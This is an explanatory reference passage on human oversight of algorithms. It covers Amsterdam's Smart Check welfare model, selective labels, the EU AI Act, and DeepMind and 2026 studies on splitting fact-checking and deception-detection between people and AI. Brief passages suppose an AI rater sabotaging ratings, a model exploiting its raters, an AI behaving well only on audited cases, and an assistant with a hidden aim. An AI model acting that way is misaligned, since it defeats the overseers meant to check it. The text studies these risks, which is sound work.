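This removed most of the gap between nationalities on the earlier applications, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the fourth measure had grown and that the model treated parents worse than before. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could be balanced between nationalities and still discriminate against, say, women with a migration background.

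### Results of the live pilot

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than the old process did, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

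The city gives a more favourable account on its research website, openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

The sources also disagree about the design. Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The steps in the register are closer to this second version. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could only compare the pilot with caseworkers' results on other applications, and the result could depend on which applications it chose. Having caseworkers screen the same applications without seeing the model's labels would have allowed a direct comparison.

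It may be fair to call the bias result "inconclusive". If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if the model treated men and women alike. The real numbers may have given stronger evidence, but a pilot of this size could detect only large differences between groups, and was even less likely to detect bias against smaller groups such as migrant women.

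### Why the city stopped, and who objected

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He had required the team to rule out unwanted discrimination, and they could not. The council agreed in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

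Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months to test and refine the model. His colleagues had some reason for optimism, since raising the threshold might have kept it from flagging too many applications. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, makes the stronger objection that stopping the model meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased, with no comparable attempt to correct their bias. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why governments hold AI to a higher standard than people.

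The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients, called for an end to the project in March 2022, before there were any results. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data was disproportionate. In response, the team removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, agrees that the old process discriminated too. De Zwart argues that the city had not shown enough need for the model to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He suggests building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied.

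Berkers is right that the fair comparison is with the caseworkers, and on the published evidence the model had not clearly outperformed them. Even if it had, the Participation Council's objection to the amount of checking would still apply. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and for agencies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026).

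### Errors found only where officials looked

Both sides relied on figures from investigations, which reveal little about people who weren't investigated. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this situation, in which past decisions determine which outcomes become known. Green and Chen's pretrial experiment also lacked outcomes for detained defendants.

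Suppose two groups of 10,000 applicants each have a 5% error rate. Officials randomly select 800 applicants from the first group and 200 from the second to check.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Applications with errors | 500 | 500 |
| Checks | 800 | 200 |
| Errors found | 40 | 10 |
| Errors found per check | 5% | 5% |
| Errors found per applicant | 0.4% | 0.1% |

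A naive model that treats every unchecked application as correct counts 40 errors in the first group and 10 in the other, so it rates the first group as four times as risky. If officials then divide the next 1,000 checks in proportion to the errors found, they will again make 800 in the first group, and the results will seem to confirm the model. If they instead make every check in the first group, they will find about 50 errors there and none in the other, and the model will never get the data needed to correct it.

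Dividing errors by checks solves the problem in this example only because officials chose people at random within each group. Smart Check was trained only on investigated cases, so it avoided the naive mistake, but caseworkers had picked those cases on suspicion. Suppose officials checked people in the second group only when the evidence was strong, and found 40 errors in 200 checks. The investigated cases would then have error rates of 5% and 20%, and a model trained on them would rate the second group as four times as risky, although the true rate in both groups is still 5%.

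Something like this might explain why the first version of Smart Check and the caseworkers had opposite biases. If caseworkers referred non-Dutch applicants only on stronger evidence, they would wrongly flag fewer of them, and investigations of those applicants would find errors more often. A model trained on the results would then rate non-Dutch applicants as riskier. The published figures fit this explanation, but they also fit another that Lighthouse Reports raises, which is that staff were readier to label a non-Dutch applicant "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation.

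The gap also affects the fairness tests. In the test on earlier applications, investigators re-examined only those the model had flagged. The journalists' analysis counts the model as correct on an unflagged application if caseworkers had seen no need to investigate it, even if it contained an error.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Banks have a similar problem, because they learn whether an applicant would repay a loan only if they grant it. Their semi-supervised response is called reject inference. In a common version, the bank trains a model on accepted applicants and uses it to predict whether each rejected applicant would have repaid. It then retrains on everyone, using these predictions as pseudo-labels. A welfare office could do the same for applicants it never investigated.

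The method assumes that investigated and uninvestigated people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to have made an error. In symbols,

P(error | x, investigated) = P(error | x, not investigated)

where x stands for everything in the model's data. The assumption fails when caseworkers act on something the data doesn't contain. Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical on file, but caseworkers investigate 100 of them because their answers on the phone didn't add up. Investigators find errors in 40 of those 100 cases. If only 18 of the other 900 applications contain errors, the true rate for all 1,000 is 5.8%. Reject inference would apply the 40% rate to the 900 and fill in about 360 errors instead of 18.

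In their 1993 paper *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?*, David Hand and William Henley were largely pessimistic. If the assumption holds, a sufficiently flexible model can already learn the right relationship from the investigated cases, so its own predictions add no information about the others. If the assumption fails, the invented outcomes are wrong, and nothing in the data shows that they are. A method that uses outside information has a better chance of working.

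*Learning under Selective Labels in the Presence of Expert Consistency* (Maria De-Arteaga, Artur Dubrawski and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2018) proposes finding cases on which almost all experts would make the same decision, and treating that decision as evidence of the missing outcome. If nearly every caseworker would let a certain kind of application through, the model is trained to rate that kind as low-risk. This uses expert knowledge that the recorded outcomes lack, but it also adds any prejudice or blind spot the caseworkers share to the training data.

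### Investigating some people at random

A random audit can break this feedback loop, because it reveals errors in groups that officials have stopped checking. After the city stopped Smart Check, Groot Wassink announced a similar measure for its human process, a pilot that would add random checks to those based on signals to see whether bias played a role. The announcement came in a letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, apparently from mid-2024.

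Most of the people in a random sample have done nothing wrong. With a 5% error rate, 1,000 random investigations would find about 50 errors and subject 950 people to an unnecessary investigation. At the Participation Council's figure of 3%, 970 people would be investigated unnecessarily. If the true rates in two groups were 5% and 10%, it would take about 430 random checks per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they were 5% and 6%, it would take more than 8,000 per group, far more than the number of applications in the whole pilot.

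A city can reduce this burden. Officials could keep investigating suspicious applications and give every other application a small, known chance of being checked, then estimate overall error rates with the weighting described for legal document review. They could also limit the random checks to a careful reading of the file, with no home visit or delay in payment, as in the city's 2022 test. A file check would miss problems that don't appear on paper, such as undeclared income, so it only partly replaces an investigation. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which avoided the selection problem but placed the burden on everyone.

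A random check also needs a different justification, because the official has no suspicion to explain and can tell the person only that the city needs the data. Some people would find random checks fairer because everyone runs the same risk. Others would see them as an intrusion without cause, especially for people who depend on the payment.

### Call workers who overruled wrong scores

According to the register, the city wrote work instructions and trained its employees so that they would not trust Smart Check too much. The mammography experiments suggest that these measures may not be enough, but a study of child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging.

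When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect there, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 the workers have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from government records. For a time, some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault made the software miscalculate some of the inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the correct and the displayed scores.

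The workers had changed their behaviour after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Because these were real cases, handled by experienced staff who did not know that researchers would later study the fault, they are better evidence about professionals than most laboratory studies of over-reliance.

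The workers probably noticed wrong scores because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they could see when a score didn't fit. But this study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what a working tool would have displayed. Staff may find such glitches easier to spot than a bias built into a working model, which affects many scores slightly without making any look strange.

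A later study of the same county suggests that workers can also counteract some bias. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation differed by 9% with the workers' decisions and would have differed by 20% with the algorithm alone. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the workers' decisions were more accurate, which is hard to establish because of the selective labels problem.

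The Allegheny workers also judged every call, using the score as one piece of evidence. Under Smart Check, the enforcement employee started from a file the model had already labelled "investigation-worthy". An employee with no independent information about the applicant has little basis for disagreeing with the label.

### Whether a human decision satisfies the law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

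Smart Check's pilot took place before the Act became law. A similar system would probably count as high-risk now, because the Act's list includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. The Act exempts some tools that only prepare for such an evaluation, but not those that profile people, and Smart Check used personal data to give every applicant a risk score.

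These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products.

On paper, Smart Check would have met much of Article 14, because staff could reject its flags and three employees handled a case before anyone lost money. But the article requires that people be able to oversee the system, and sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Overseeing individual cases is also a poor way to find bias. An employee who checks one file at a time cannot see that the model wrongly flags women 22% more often than men, because seeing this requires comparing the results for many applicants, as the city's analysts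 did. And since the final decision concerns the benefit, a wrongly selected applicant has already been investigated by the time an official approves the payment.

The Dutch tax authority recently won a court case by pointing to the role of human decisions. An algorithm had selected a small accounting firm's VAT refund claim for review. After an audit covering five years, the firm owed more than €64,000 in extra tax, plus fines. It argued that the selection was a fully automated decision, which European data protection law restricts. The tax authority replied that the algorithm only makes a first selection from about 2.6 million such returns a year, and that employees decide what happens next. The court sided with the tax authority, partly because the firm had offered no concrete facts that cast doubt on the authority's account, as Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Rechtbank* (2026) reports. People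 outside the agency will usually struggle to find such facts about how an algorithm selected them. The ruling doesn't interpret Article 14, but it shows how much human involvement can matter in court.

Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiments with Chen, thinks laws rely too heavily on this step. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He concludes that the policies legitimise flawed systems, reassure the public, and let agencies and vendors blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

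Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. The Allegheny study is the kind of evidence he has in mind, though it would support oversight only where staff have information and authority similar to what the Allegheny staff had.

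Amsterdam consulted widely, published its plans and measured its caseworkers' bias. But the city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start it, and had no vote on whether it should go ahead. Institutional review can also fail, since the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved the project. The Participation Council objected, but the city could ignore its advice.

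Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that the law should distinguish between kinds of human involvement. They borrow three categories from the theory of computation:

- **Monitoring.** The machine produces a result by itself, and a person only watches it or can switch it off.
- **A single action at the end.** The machine prepares the case and puts one question to a person, whose answer becomes the result.
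- **Repeated interaction.** The machine and the person exchange questions and answers, and each answer can change what the machine does next.

They argue that assigning legal responsibility unavoidably trades off against explaining technically how a system reached its result. A person who is closely involved can more reasonably share responsibility, but the person's repeated exchanges with the machine make the outcome harder to trace. They also list ways oversight can fail for reasons outside the person's control, and warn against making that person a scapegoat.

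The first human check in Smart Check comes closest to the second category. The model picked the application, and an employee decided only whether it needed investigating. An employee who wrongly said yes would share the responsibility, but they had not chosen the training data, the 0.56 threshold or the definition of fairness. Applications without a flag did not go through this check, although benefits staff could still raise questions about them.

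## Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment

Developers of language models need to know whether their models' answers are true, and they increasingly use other AI models instead of people to check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether dividing the checking between an AI and people produces more correct judgments than leaving it all to either one. Amsterdam knew the outcome only for applicants whom officials had investigated, but these researchers had a reference answer for every case. They could therefore count the AI's errors on the cases that their selection rule left to it.

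### How the AI and the people rated each sentence

The test set held 1,918 sentences from responses that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. An illustrative example is the claim that certain nutrients fertilise algae, made in response to a user who asks why some lakes are green. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence "accurate" or "inaccurate", and the majority label counted as correct.

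The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had fine-tuned on fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for pages that supported or contradicted each claim.
3. It selected word-for-word quotations from the search results as evidence.
4. It explained, citing those quotations, whether each claim was accurate.
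5. It rated the whole sentence, which counted as accurate only if every claim was.

The researchers ran this process 50 times per sentence and discarded runs that broke the required format, which left 33 on average. The majority rating among the remaining runs became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that gave this answer became its confidence. If 20 of 33 runs produce the rating "accurate", the answer is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. The AI can be wrong with a confidence of 1 if all 33 runs rely on the same mistaken web page.

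The human ratings came from 475 people recruited through Prolific, an online service that supplies study participants. The researchers screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. The participants researched the sentences online without seeing the AI's work, and each sentence received 5.5 usable ratings on average. The researchers used the majority rating and counted ties as "inaccurate".

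### Where the 1.6-point gain comes from

If the AI's confidence is 0.62 or lower, the people's majority rating decides. Otherwise the AI's rating stands. The sentence whose runs split 20 to 13 has a confidence of 0.61, so the people's rating is used. A split of 21 to 12 would give 0.64, and the AI's rating would stand. Unlike learned deferral, this rule doesn't use an estimate of how well people will rate a particular sentence.

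The rule sent 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the set, to people. The top row of the table is calculated from the published figures in the other two rows.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI correct | People correct (majority vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The overall gain is the share of sentences sent to people multiplied by people's advantage on those sentences:

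280/1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 0.146 × 10.8 points ≈ 1.6 points

Combining the AI's and people's judgments raises accuracy from the AI's 87.7% to 89.3%. The paper's appendix gives the accuracy of the same people's majority vote on all sentences as 84.7% instead of 80.6%. Using the appendix's figure would raise the 82% in the table to 87%. People are less accurate than the AI overall on either figure, and the combined result doesn't depend on which is right.

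Sending people the sentences the AI is unsure about works here because the AI's accuracy drops much further than theirs on those sentences. Giving people 280 random sentences would have lowered overall accuracy slightly, to about 87%, because they would mostly have replaced better ratings with worse ones. In the medical regulator's example, even human review of a random tenth of the files reduced errors, so the DeepMind result is better evidence for selection.

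Sending 280 sentences to people reduced the number of errors by about 30. The AI made roughly 236 errors in total, including 111 on those 280 sentences, while people got about 80 of the 280 wrong. At the participants' average pace of 25 ratings an hour, rating the 280 sentences took about 60 hours, or two hours of work for each error removed.

The AI made its other 125 errors, more than half of the total, on sentences above the threshold, which people would not see if a company used the rule. Perfect human raters could therefore have raised the combined accuracy to only 93.5%.

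In a later round, people rated all 1,918 sentences with the AI's help, a setup similar to the full review described at the start of this reference. They did better than people without help but no better than the AI alone. People and the AI together did better than the AI alone only when the rule limited people to cases where the AI was unsure.

### A threshold chosen on the test sentences

Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it was among the thresholds that scored highest on these same 1,918 sentences. The best of many thresholds usually scores well partly by luck, so the rule would probably gain less than 1.6 points on new sentences. They say a key limitation is that they had no separate set of sentences for choosing the threshold.

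Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. But the size of the gain is uncertain. Treating the human and AI ratings as independent, a rough 95% interval for people's advantage over the AI on the 280 sentences is 3 to 19 points. The overall gain could therefore be between 0.4 and 2.7 points, without adjusting for the choice of threshold.

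Later rounds collected new human ratings and again found a gain at the 0.62 threshold, but they used the same sentences and the same AI ratings. If the AI did unusually badly on these 280 sentences, the gain would have been inflated in every round. A developer using this rule should set the threshold on one group of sentences and measure the result on another. The developer would also need to reset the threshold for each new AI rater, because a newer model's runs might agree with each other more often without being right more often.

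The reference answers also add some uncertainty. The researchers reviewed a portion and found it very accurate, but they don't report an error rate. Trained fact-checkers probably make more mistakes on difficult sentences too, and a few wrong reference answers would matter when the whole gain is 30 sentences.

### Nine ways to show the AI's work

The researchers next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. This was a difficult test because the AI was less accurate than people on those sentences. Jain and colleagues list ten forms of assistance, one of which is no assistance. They assigned different people to each condition and had them rate the 611 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or lower.

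Eight of the nine kinds of help showed raters part or all of the AI's output:

- **Search results** were the AI's queries and the pages they returned, with short extracts.
- **Evidence** was the quotations the AI had selected, with links. Raters who saw evidence could also see the search results.
- **Reasoning** was the AI's explanation of whether each claim was accurate.
- **Judgement** was the AI's label, such as "accurate".
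- **Confidence** was a percentage with a word such as "low" or "high".

In the ninth, called debate, raters saw two full outputs without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters, which is lower than that of a majority vote. "Better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences from raters who had no help.

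| What raters saw | Overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence | 73.3%, better | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Evidence and reasoning | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
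| Judgement | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Judgement and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgement | 69.8%, no clear change | 86%, better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgement and confidence | No clear change | 84%, better | Worse |
| Debate | 64.9%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Evidence alone was the only form of AI assistance that significantly improved raters' overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and judgement helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters' accuracy fell from 61.5% to roughly 45% (calculated from the other figures), which cancelled most of the benefit.

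The case for evidence as the best of the nine kinds of help is weaker than it looks in the table. Its overall gain had a p-value of 0.023, but if none of the nine had any effect, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one would differ this clearly from no help. Evidence also scored significantly higher than only two of the others, debate and judgement with confidence. Unassisted accuracy is 69.3% in one of the paper's charts, rather than 67.3%, which would cut the gain from 6 points to 4, although the lower figure fits the separate figures for right and wrong AI ratings better.

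### Why quotations helped more than answers

Jain and colleagues suggest that quotations can be useful even when the AI reaches the wrong conclusion from them. For example, an AI checking a sentence that says a bridge opened in 1932 might find a page saying that construction began in 1923 and the bridge opened in 1932, confuse the two dates and rate the sentence "inaccurate". A rater who sees only the quotation may still read it correctly, but one who also sees the label and an explanation of the supposed error may accept the AI's mistake.

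According to the paper's abstract, showing raters the AI's explanations, confidence scores and judgements leads to over-reliance, but the detailed results support a narrower claim. Raters did significantly worse on sentences the AI had misjudged only when they saw its judgement together with its confidence, or with its evidence and reasoning. Their accuracy on those sentences was also slightly lower when they saw the judgement alone, or reasoning without a judgement, but neither drop was significant. Raters may find a judgement more persuasive when something appears to support it.

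Raters over-relied on the assistant even though they had read that it made mistakes and a notice above its output said it could be misleading. In a separate test, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of anyone who rated at least 80% of sentences correctly. Overall accuracy did not rise significantly, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgement still over-relied on them.

The raters seem to have read the AI's output and been persuaded by it. Yin and colleagues explain over-reliance as a sensible way to save effort when checking is rarely worthwhile, but that doesn't fit this experiment well. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so checking had a good chance of being worthwhile, and raters spent longer on each sentence with every form of AI help than without any.

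In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answers and could then check them online. After this research, they were more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Raters in DeepMind's evidence condition never saw the AI's answer, which may have helped them as much as the quotations did.

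### Practised raters and the 91.3% result

The experiment with nine kinds of help collected too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues ran the evidence condition again with more raters, averaging 6.4 ratings per sentence. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, 24 percentage points better than the AI. Multiplying that difference by 0.146 gives a gain of 3.5 points and, allowing for rounding, the published combined accuracy of 91.3%.

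This is 2 points above the 89.3% for people without help, but the comparison is not a fair test of the evidence because the 89.3% came from the first round, and people from earlier rounds could join the new one. The researchers then tested four conditions together, again with experienced raters, this time collecting about 3.6 ratings per sentence. The table shows combined accuracy at the 0.62 threshold, using majority votes.

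| What experienced raters saw | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgement | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgement and confidence | 88.9% |

The benefit of showing raters evidence had almost disappeared. Individual raters without help were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3% in the earlier experiment. Those who saw the AI's full output were right on 70.0%, significantly less than raters without help. Routing these sentences to humans still improved accuracy, because every group was more accurate on them than the AI.

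Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice. That is plausible, but participants chose whether to come back, and better or more motivated raters may have been more likely to do so. The same person could also take part in more than one condition. Whether the change came from practice or from who returned, a company would have to test its assistant on its own staff, and again once they had some experience, because help that works for newcomers may hold experienced people back.

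None of these raters were specialists in the subjects they checked. Specialists might correct more of the AI's errors, but they might also gain little from quotations, as the experienced raters did. The next section describes how Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) test the same idea more widely in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*.

The researchers also did not retrain the AI on the human labels, so the experiment tests routing but not a full learning loop. An active-learning system that selects cases by uncertainty would send people the same kind of sentence. If it had trained on the majority labels for the 280 sentences, it would have used labels that were about 29% wrong in the first round and about 15% wrong in the round that produced the 91.3% result. The human labels were more accurate than the AI's own, which were wrong about 40% of the time for those sentences,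 but a learning method that treated the human labels as certain would have learned many mistakes.

### Reasons to keep people involved

If an AI rater is more accurate than people overall, a developer might reasonably ask whether to keep paying people. Jain and colleagues argue that people should remain a source of "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people supervise AI systems, including systems more capable than themselves.

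One of the DeepMind researchers' reasons for combining human and AI ratings is that AI abilities are uneven, so people may still do better on some cases even in fields where the AI is better on average. A combination of people and an AI rater might also be harder for a model in training to exploit than either alone. Another reason is that a sufficiently advanced AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings. People can do that too, but institutions have much more experience guarding against dishonest people.

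The researchers' last reason is that people's values change, and that people are by definition more accurate than an AI about what people want. The experiment offers some support for the claim about uneven abilities, but it cannot test the claim about values, because each sentence had a reference answer that did not depend on what the raters wanted.

Jain has since left Google DeepMind to start a nonprofit that continues this work. Its announcement, *Sampura Research Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment*, proposes to build better "judges", meaning people, AI systems or combinations of the two that assess how another AI behaves. The founders plan to compare these judges on a public leaderboard. One reader objects that reasonable people disagree about some of the proposed subjects, such as cultural bias, so it is unclear what the leaderboard would count as correct.

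Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, thinks the industry relies too much on general benchmarks. According to AI Now Institute's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models*, she points out that trials test a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient, so regulators do not call it safe in general. Her criticism also applies to the 0.62 threshold, which worked for one AI rater on one kind of sentence. A hospital or law firm would have no reason to adopt it.

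### Could a prediction of human judgement replace people?

After Bridgers, Jain and colleagues posted a summary of the work on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety, a commenter objected to the argument about values. The commenter wrote that people's answers don't directly reveal their values, because people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answer when they think about how they reached it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) makes the related point that asking people which of two options they prefer may produce less accurate answers than asking which they prefer in light of a particular argument.

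Bridgers answered on behalf of the authors that people can certainly be wrong about what their values imply, but she claimed that an AI's action cannot fit human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions for judging. She suggested a procedure for writing a constitution, a set of principles for an AI to follow. Carefully chosen people would discuss a series of questions, and the AI would turn their answers into a draft with examples of how it would act. They would then criticise the draft, and the AI could point out contradictions between their criticisms. People would decide whether the result was acceptable.

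The commenter doubted that better procedures would make people accurate, because people's conclusions can shift with what they happen to have read or how someone frames an argument. They thought developers should instead look for an account of human values that holds up despite this inconsistency. The commenter also argued that the committee might not need to meet if an AI could accurately predict its response to any proposal and use the prediction as feedback. An AI that predicts physical systems well could do this, since a committee is a physical system. A real committee might be less safe, because an AI could manipulate its members.

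Bridgers then asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. Checking them would require some human input. If the predictions proved accurate, people could give less input, but human values would continue to change, and an AI might behave differently after its release than in training.

She has found the weak point in the commenter's argument, which assumes the prediction is accurate but gives no way to check. Checking it would require a real committee to judge at least a random sample of the proposals, so the committee would still have to exist, even if it rarely met.

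However, an AI that predicts verdicts accurately on past proposals may not do so on very different ones, and an AI that could recognise the audited cases could behave well only on those. The commenter's point about inconsistency also applies to the audit. If the committee would give a different verdict next month, or after hearing the arguments in a different order, the auditors would first have to decide which verdict the AI should have predicted.

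## Two larger tests in 2026 of dividing oversight between people and AI

Google DeepMind's experiment covered one task, checking sentences against the web. People who oversee AI systems also have to judge specialist answers, read long documents and notice when an AI assistant is deceiving someone. Two studies in 2026 tried the same division of work on a wider mix of tasks, and routing added little in either. Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind experiment, directed both studies, so they are not independent of it, but disappointing results are somewhat more credible when they come from researchers who hope the approach will work.

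### Four more right answers out of 952

In May 2026 Xu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind RLTHF, reported results on 1,886 questions from nine existing sources. They included logic puzzles and questions about graduate-level science, stories many pages long and facts that take a web search to find. Three of the sources were collections of transcripts in which an AI assistant might have a hidden aim, and raters had to say whether its behaviour was suspicious.

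The AI rater, GPT-5-mini, answered each question 20 times. Xu and colleagues used its most frequent answer and averaged the confidence it stated when giving that answer. About 420 people recruited through Prolific answered the same questions, and the majority answer among three people counted as the human answer. The researchers excluded one source of questions because the AI answered 98% of them correctly. They used 40% of the remaining questions to adjust the confidence scores and choose thresholds, then measured the results on the other 952.

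| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 390 (41.0%) | 85 (8.9%) |
| People wrong | 266 (27.9%) | 211 (22.2%) |

The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the questions and people on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, or four more right answers than the AI alone (calculated from the published rates). Three of the four came from the web-search questions, and the fourth came from a science set in which the correct option was always listed first. Participants picked the first option 38% of the time in that set and 21% of the time in other multiple-choice sets, so the order may have helped them. The researchers estimated that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain this small, so the true gain could be zero.

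A router that chose the right answer whenever either people or the AI had one would have scored 77.8%. The actual rule scored much lower because it sent people only nine of the 85 questions that they got right and the AI got wrong. The AI's average confidence on those 85 questions was 65%, compared with 77% on questions that only the AI got right and 81% on those that both got right. But its confidence was lowest, at 52%, on questions that both got wrong, so low confidence mostly marked questions that were hard for people too. Even the best single confidence threshold, chosen using the test answers, would have scored only 69.5%.

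The AI's confidence was least useful on the transcripts, which made up 19% of the test questions but a third of the 85 that only people got right. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating confidence on the transcripts, and none separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones noticeably better than chance. People and the AI also tended to notice different things. In one collection, people caught attempts at social manipulation that the AI missed, while the AI caught technical threats that people missed. Xu and colleagues suggest using the type of threat, instead of confidence, to decide which cases go to people and which to the AI.

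### Two suggested answers, or a question cut into parts

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the questions from each source where the AI was least confident. In top-2 assistance, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own answer.

In subtask delegation, the AI split each question into an average of about nine smaller ones and answered each with a stated confidence. People had to answer the roughly one-fifth on which its confidence was below 80%, and could override its other answers. The AI then combined everything into a final answer. The table shows accuracy on the 122 low-confidence questions in the test set.

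| | Individual answers | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| People with two suggested answers | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| People with subtasks | 26.3% | 29.5% |
| AI alone | 37.7% | 37.7% |

Two suggestions raised individual accuracy by about ten percentage points, but raised the accuracy of a majority vote by only three points (four questions). About two-thirds of the individual gain came from questions that the AI had answered correctly (calculated from the published rates). People's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on those questions and from 19.3% to 24.6% on the questions the AI got wrong, though the second increase was not statistically significant.

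Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. Participants did adopt an AI suggestion 61% of the time when the AI was wrong, but their accuracy on those questions did not fall. The suggestions mostly failed to help people correct the AI, which is a milder problem than making them worse at correcting it. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

Subtask delegation helped with questions that chain several facts together, because a person can look up each fact separately. Majority accuracy rose from 45% to 55% on the web-search questions, though there were only 20 of them. It rose from 37.5% to 62.5% on the long stories, but almost no subtasks there reached a person, and the AI also scored 62.5% by itself.

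The method got all 17 transcripts wrong. The AI had divided up the topic of each conversation instead of the question to be answered about it. For example, it turned a conversation about gardening, in which the assistant had a hidden aim, into ten questions about gardening. None was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so people checking only those questions couldn't catch the problem.

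Neither kind of help improved the overall result. With routing, the result on the full test set was 69.3% for two suggestions and 69.2% for subtasks.

### Opportunity, risk and the perfect router

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) is a later, larger study of 3,957 items from eight datasets. At least three of the 416 raters, again from Prolific, judged each item under each of three conditions. The tasks included cultural knowledge, web-search facts, choosing the better of two chatbot replies, deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and detecting deception. The AI raters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

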